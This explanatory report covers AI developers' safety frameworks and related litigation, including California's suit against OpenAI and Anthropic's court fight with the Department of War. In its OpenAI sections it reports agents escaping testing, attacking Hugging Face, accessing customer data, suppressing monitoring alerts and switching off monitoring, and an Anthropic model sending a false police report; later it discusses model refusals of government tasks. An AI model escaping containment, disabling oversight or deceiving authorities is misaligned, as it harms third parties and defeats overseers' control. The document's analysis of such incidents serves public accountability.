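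Zhu also found that companies were less likely to disclose a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it. On the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. This fits decoupling better than carelessness, which would leave both kinds of change undisclosed equally often. But on the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the general subject about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the change clear when it weakened a commitment.

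### How far to trust the count

Anthropic's AI model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu, the only human who checked the coding independently, reviewed about a third of Claude's decisions individually. Three repeat runs by the same model produced some different codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 codes and had new copies of the model redo them without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. All of these models were Anthropic's, and the documents studied included Anthropic's own frameworks. Another company's model or a human might have made different mistakes.

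The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. There, the two additional models' agreement with Zhu fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because announced and partly announced changes are hard to tell apart. The re-examination moved 80 changes from silent to partly announced and helped cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 30% is therefore a rough figure.

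The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. If each section counts as one change, and counts as announced when the company announced any part of it, the strict rate is 49%. There is also no similar study of other safety policies, such as those of banks or airlines, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

These doubts matter less for the legal argument. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but the justification need not list what changed. Even the EU's changelog can be general, such as a line saying that safeguards have become less prescriptive. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference, but there is no sign that it made companies less silent about their changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material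 change and its direction. This would take little effort, because companies already know what they changed and a redline would supply most of the list.

### Do companies promise less when the promise is binding?

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic appears to have retreated from its promises just as they became enforceable. Under the previous version, if a model in training matched one that needed Anthropic's stricter security standard, the company would pause training until that standard was in place. The nearest equivalent in the new version is a promise to delay development if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

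Anthropic was open about its change of direction. In the announcement, which Zhu quotes, the company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve, along with recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors continued. A promise that a company would never keep has little value, and the new version added 26 commitments, including one to publish risk reports every three to six months.

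Critics objected to the loss of a clear stopping point. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that if companies judge their own risks against those of their competitors, standards could fall across the industry. The old promise applied whatever other companies did, which made it unattractive to Anthropic but valuable to everyone else.

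SB 53 is probably not the main cause of this retreat. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If that division holds, the promise to pause was not legally binding in California when Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic had also begun weakening the promise in October 2024, when it replaced a general commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Across all the companies, 78% of changes loosened existing commitments before SB 53 took effect, and 72% did afterwards.

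The law's influence is easier to see in the separation of the two documents, which lets a company make ambitious promises in one and legally safer ones in the other. For example, the old policy said that Anthropic expected renowned experts to test its security independently. The new policy left this out. The compliance framework makes a vaguer promise, easier to enforce but also easier to keep, that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

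SB 53 may bind a company to a safety policy even if the company calls it voluntary. The law defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy qualifies. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the policy whether or not it qualifies as a framework.

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company reducing a promise to the legal minimum. It used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, the interval in both SB 53 and the EU Code, and wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Meta's commitments, by contrast, became stronger overall that April, when the company added 57 new ones and strengthened slightly more of its existing ones than it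 loosened.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily make the same comparison for its compliance framework. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and reports revisions to the danger thresholds in each of the last three. But when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that had hosted them, so readers could not check Anthropic's description of the changes against the texts.

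## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements

An AI company that rewrites its safety policy can still be sued over what it told the public while the old version was in force. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people about how carefully it tested its models. His main claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is decades older than SB 53 and bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practices by any business.

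### How a promise becomes a duty

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had the power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices since 1938, and it built much of American privacy enforcement on companies' voluntary statements about themselves. In the 1990s it had no general privacy law to enforce, but companies had begun to post privacy policies on their websites, partly to persuade Congress that they could regulate themselves. The FTC treated these policies as claims that could be false.

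The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had given marketers details such as members' income and marital status after promising not to do so without permission. A few years later, the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 subscribers to a reminder service for patients, many of whom took Prozac. The FTC still called this deception because Lilly had promised confidentiality, which implied that it took reasonable precautions. The FTC alleged that Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee who sent the email. A company can therefore mislead people about a safeguard even when the failure that exposes it is accidental.

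Both companies settled. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it negotiates an order, often lasting twenty years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it. Facebook could have rewritten its promises at any time, but it could not change the order on its own. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog counted more than 170 FTC privacy complaints by 2014 and found that nearly all had ended in settlements or been dropped. Lawyers study the settlements as if they were precedents, although judges have tested very few of them.

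### Why vague promises are safer

American courts call vague self-praise "puffery" and don't treat it as a factual claim, because they assume that reasonable people ignore it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1918 that there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously". In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Without such a rule, companies could sue one another over every slogan.

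The same reasoning can protect a company's declared values. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, championed the company's ethics code but resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken its standards of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, reasoning that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and is not a claim that everyone obeys it.

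Under the puffery rule, a company takes little legal risk by writing "safety is at the heart of everything we do." It takes more by writing that it monitors every test around the clock, because its own logs may show that the claim is false. The rule therefore favors the noncommittal wording that Stelling and colleagues criticized in safety frameworks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models ran as agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction. According to California's complaint, as summarized with AI assistance in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

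OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In an August 26 report, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and compromised parts of its own research systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. It presumably meant its own customers, in which case both accounts can be true, but a hurried reader could easily have taken this to mean that nobody's data was involved.

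### What California alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta compares OpenAI's public assurances with what the state believes the company did. He makes the allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved.

| OpenAI's assurance, as Bonta describes it | OpenAI's conduct, as Bonta alleges it |
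|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. |
| Its test environments were strong enough to keep models from doing damage outside. | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It deliberately left out or removed the protections of its public models during training and experiments. |
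| It monitored its models robustly. | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. |

Removing protections during a test can be sensible. A model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could, so testers often need a version that won't refuse. But removing protections makes the test environment more important, and the state objects that OpenAI did so without making sure the environment would contain the model.

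Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire, these include the Preparedness Framework, which called for a continuous, robust monitoring system that OpenAI allegedly never put in place. SB 53 can make breaking a framework an offense in itself, but the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the breach matters mainly as evidence that OpenAI described its practices falsely.

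The nuisance claim rests on OpenAI's testing, not on what the company said. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a community's shared rights, such as a factory fouling a town's air. Bonta argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, he fears that escaped agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals or banks. The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

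The defendants are OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The state wants a court order that makes OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the Hugging Face hack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

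Other labs have this problem too. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a suit under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. This may make it unfair to sue only one company, but it doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI said it had constant oversight when it did not.

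At a press conference, Bonta said that nobody should "pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. OpenAI does not seem to have blamed machines in its reply. Bonta's position faces little legal difficulty, since OpenAI is a legal person and the agents are not.

### Eighty incidents, of which the public knew 27

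According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The two numbers may be counts of different things. "Losing control" could cover both a break-in and an agent that briefly visited a website it should not have, and OpenAI may have published only the incidents that affected outsiders. Its staff may also have found some of the incidents only when they searched old records after July. Any of these explanations might be reasonable, but only OpenAI has the records needed to confirm them.

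Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". It says the company supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

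The state sued less than seven weeks after serving that subpoena, and large companies often negotiate for months about what they must provide. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to be careful, since a full account of how agents escaped could help an attacker. That risk is a good reason not to publish the records, but a weaker reason not to show them to investigators in confidence.

This is the kind of information asymmetry Nemitz described, though the state is at less of a disadvantage than the public because the attorney general could demand a number and get it. If the suit goes ahead, the state can also request internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can order OpenAI to comply while keeping sensitive details sealed. Even if California loses, it may learn more from the case than it would have from any safety framework.

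### What the state would have to prove

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable members of the public. This is easier than proving fraud, because the state need not show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. The standard is also harsher on the company than SB 53, which excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith. A judge would probably decide the case alone, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

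The state first needs statements specific enough to be false. "Robust" monitoring is close to puffery, because people can disagree about what counts as robust. A claim of "constant" or "continuous" monitoring is much easier to test, because a judge could find it untrue if no person or automated system watched the agents for two days.

A security failure does not by itself prove that a company lied about its security. California's case is therefore stronger if the monitoring did not exist, or if staff saw the warnings and continued anyway, than if a reasonable system missed something new. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves both possibilities open. The state will need OpenAI's internal records to find out which is true.

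The state may find it hardest to show that the statements mattered to the people who heard them. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker contains unreleased models, and even fewer have read the Preparedness Framework. The state could point to business customers, who ask suppliers about security. It could also argue that OpenAI's reputation for caution helped it win the public's trust. But Bonta says that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings help show that OpenAI knew the danger, but they also make it harder to argue that the public was unaware of it.

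OpenAI may also argue that its safety statements are part of a public debate and deserve full First Amendment protection. Nike made a similar argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it in 1998 under the same California law for allegedly lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike said it had been answering critics on a matter of public importance. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike 4–3, holding that a company's factual claims about its own operations count as commercial speech if it makes them to maintain its sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without a decision, so the question remains open nationally.

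If the deception claim fails, the state could still argue that the testing itself was "unfair", although California courts disagree about what that word requires. It also has the nuisance claim, on which precedents are mixed. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 another California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid makers because the local governments that sued had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. Causation looks simpler in OpenAI's case because its agents attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas opioids reached patients through doctors' prescriptions. But the harm so far is much narrower, and a nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, so the state would have to rely heavily on the other attacks and on the risk of worse ones.

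The size of any penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If the judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would first have to show that OpenAI's statements had reached them.

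A court order could matter more than the money. An order to monitor every test or report every escape would bind OpenAI until a judge agreed to change it. If OpenAI intentionally broke the order, it could have to pay up to $6,000 per violation, and more if the judge found it in contempt of court.

### The attorney general's second hold on OpenAI

Bonta can also supervise OpenAI as a charity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to develop AI "for the benefit of humanity". San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that California law requires such a nonprofit to use its resources solely for the public interest, and that the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing this.

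This gave Bonta influence when OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025. A coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation urged him to keep charitable assets, which it estimated at more than $300 billion, from going to investors. Bonta reviewed the plan alongside Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. During the review, in September 2025, they also sent the company a joint letter about reports of how its products treated children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

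In October 2025, both allowed the restructuring with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Bonta signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

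That committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorney general notice of major changes to its governance. These commitments are an outside standard because OpenAI can't drop them by publishing a new version, as it can with the Preparedness Framework.

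Enforcing the conditions depends on two elected officials, who may be busy, cautious or friendly to the company, because members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's duties. Bonta helped design the safeguards and might find it awkward to argue a year later that they were too weak. The promises also apply poorly to the Hugging Face attack. The power to halt a release does little to control experiments with an unreleased model, and a rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce because a court would have to establish their motives.

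These difficulties may explain why Bonta sued under consumer and nuisance law, although he has not ruled out using the agreement later. His two roles also conflict slightly, because any penalty the Foundation pays would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

### Do such suits encourage honesty or silence?

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own research. Boone reports that Bonta cites two of the company's findings. In early October, OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published a finding that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at a competing company could reasonably conclude that their own researchers should publish less.

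Nike drew that conclusion after its defeat in 2002. It withheld its corporate responsibility report that year and cut back its public statements on labor conditions. In 2005 it resumed reporting and disclosed more than before, publishing the names and addresses of more than 700 factories. By then the case had ended in a $1.5 million settlement, and California's voters had made it harder for private citizens to bring such suits. The ruling therefore did harm by leading Nike to disclose less, but the harm was temporary, and the lower legal risk may have helped end it.

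Companies can also protect themselves by writing longer statements that are no clearer. In a 2021 analysis of about a million privacy policies, Ryan Amos and colleagues found that the policies had more than doubled in length over two decades and become somewhat harder to read. New laws requiring more disclosure explain part of this growth, but decades of FTC enforcement did not produce policies that ordinary people could use.

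Disclosing some incidents can be riskier for a company than disclosing none, because a company that publishes 27 can be accused of hiding the rest, while one that publishes none has made no claim that could be called misleading. A deception law alone can't fix this, because it punishes false statements and some half-truths but seldom requires a company to disclose anything. The incident reports required by SB 53 are confidential, so they don't inform the public, and many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may not have been serious enough to require one.

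The suit gives companies one reason to be candid. OpenAI's legal trouble comes more from allegedly claiming to have its models under control than from admitting that they are dangerous, so a developer that had openly described its monitoring as incomplete would be harder to sue for deception. It would still face the nuisance claim, and its admission would help prove that it knew the risk. A judge or a settlement could make candor less risky by requiring OpenAI to report every loss of control under a fixed definition and giving it credit for reporting early. Competitors could still publish nothing about their own losses of control unless a law required them to.

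## Anthropic and the US Department of War

California sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to live up to its safety statements, whereas Anthropic came into conflict with the federal government because it refused to give up two of its commitments. Anthropic had used a contract to limit what the US military could do with its AI model. When the Department of War (the name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order in September 2025) insisted on removing the limits, both sides ended up defending their values in court.

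### From two contract terms to a national security label

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The relationship was good for most of two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would pick a target and launch a weapon by itself.

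These limits existed only as contract terms. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing them.

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

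Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

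At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He formally designated the company under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court on March 9.

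### Who decides how the military uses AI

In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight, within limits that Congress and the courts set. Voters can't remove the head of a software company. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to keep track of what each model could do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

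The department also wanted a tool it could depend on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a flat ban. But an exception that required a phone call would be of little use to a commander in the middle of an attack.

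Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. The company had trained and tested Claude and did not think the model was reliable enough to attack people without human control. Its argument about surveillance was more political. Amodei told Michael that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, the government can already buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost everyone.

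Anthropic's expertise supports the first argument better than the second, because its engineers know how Claude fails but have no special authority on whether surveillance law is adequate. A company can still decline to sell something without such authority.

"Any lawful use" also protects the public less than it seems to. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is a directive that the department itself can rewrite. Officials can also be wrong about surveillance law for years before anyone outside finds out. In 2013, a leak revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The collection continued well after the leak, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorized it.

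Both sides accepted that the department could buy AI from another company, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a supplier that refused its terms.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The department used two laws, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that the laws grant separate powers, which is why it needed two lawsuits.

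| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, take data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
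| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws let the department bar a company from contracts and subcontracts, and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In its 2012 instructions for the first version of the older law, the department described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the use of that law against Anthropic unprecedented.

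### Judge Lin examines the government's reasons

Judge Rita Lin heard the case under the older law in San Francisco and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was still negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

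Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do so because it has no access to a model once the department installs it. The government did not dispute this evidence. Michael repeated this fear in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of the next one a week later, and the government eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

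The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could also secretly build in flaws. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, which left it arguing only that it did not trust Anthropic.

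Lin thought the government's conduct made even that hard to believe. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to declare Anthropic essential to national security and to call it a risk. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

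### Retaliation, due process and the statute

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for criticizing the government. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

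Lin relied on the officials' own statements as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that contract negotiations are not protected speech and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. But Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and no one in the department had called them a security risk. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

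This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's terms of service as well as its attitude, and Hegseth first threatened the designation to change those terms. Both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, but it could also mean refusing to drop the limits. She decided the question without a trial, which a judge may do only if the evidence leaves no real dispute.

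But the breadth of the punishment supports her conclusion. Stopping a contractor from using Claude for its civilian customers does not protect a military system, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order it.

Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic its reasons and a chance to reply before publicly labeling it a danger and barring it from federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that required advance notice for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the department had listed as a Chinese military company. Notice might have made a practical difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models.

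Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a risk. Congress had been concerned about secret sabotage by adversaries, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department had not explained why milder measures would fail, either internally or in the six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees. As in Calvert Cliffs, officials had to show that they had considered what the statute required.

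Lin issued a permanent injunction and canceled the designation, according to Techdirt's *Supply chain risk stories*. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The department can still stop buying Claude.

Anthropic had estimated that the government's actions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half its revenue from defense-related customers. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had risen since then. Lin gave this little weight because a temporary injunction had protected Anthropic since March 26.

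### The D.C. Circuit defers to the department

The department won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law. The majority's two main reasons were that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether the model would do what they needed.

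The 2018 law suited this reasoning better than the older law did. Under it, a "person" who might "manipulate" a product need not be an enemy. The harms it lists also include acts that "deny" or "disrupt" a product's use, and a model that refuses a task could be said to do either. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

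Critics think the majority stretched the definition. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious code, which suggests that Congress meant something similarly underhanded. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling although the law's history points to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable because nearly all software comes with some limits on its use.

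*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) defends the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is true, but the department could have stopped buying Claude without applying the label. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. However, other contractors sold the military products that included Claude, so ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have removed it completely. This was probably the department's best reason for using the statute, although Lin found no mention of it in Michael's memo.

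The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then gave the company a fair chance to object. It also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the split, since Republican presidents appointed all three judges. Trump appointed the two in the majority, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

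### Anthropic's stated values as evidence of risk

The majority drew on Anthropic's own account of how it shapes Claude's values. In January 2026, the company published an 84-page "constitution" for training the model. Sibarium (2026) explains in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the constitution is meant to instill "good judgment" and "ethical character" instead of a fixed list of rules.

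Katsas quoted a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that this training makes Claude balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. He also quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic had presented these as reasons to trust the model, but the majority used them to show that the company builds its own preferences into a product that soldiers might have to rely on.

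That is a fair worry for a military buyer. Anthropic could give up a contract term with a signature, but it would have to retrain Claude to change how the model weighs privacy against an order. The worry is also better founded than Michael's fear of a remote shutdown, because nobody disputes that Anthropic trains values into its models.

However, there is little evidence that those values had caused trouble for the military. The one refusal Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The military uses a separate version, Claude Gov. Anthropic wrote in the constitution that the document covers general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

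Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training makes a product a security risk, a company that publishes its approach mainly makes the case against itself easier to prove. California's suit against OpenAI creates a similar incentive to disclose less. But secrecy would be worse for the department, because a supplier's undisclosed values pose a greater risk to it than disclosed ones.

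### Why the two courts disagreed

The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict. A company that openly insists on its terms may not be an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, but it could still be a "person" who might "manipulate" one. So Lin could be right about the older law and the majority right about the newer one.

The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a designation, the president's ban for all agencies, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain, which was easier to connect to military needs.

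Lin and the majority weighed even the same facts differently, most clearly in the dispute over the foreign operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another supplier. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action to stop it and that Amodei had assured the department he had no objection. The majority considered it enough that the episode had left the department uncertain.

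This reflects how much each court deferred to the department on national security. Lin accepted that she owed the department deference but still wanted some evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse, they contrasted the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the April order.

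A court that knows little about a war has good reason to be cautious. But it can check whether a supplier can switch off a model, and doing so doesn't require the court to second-guess any military decision. In its April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

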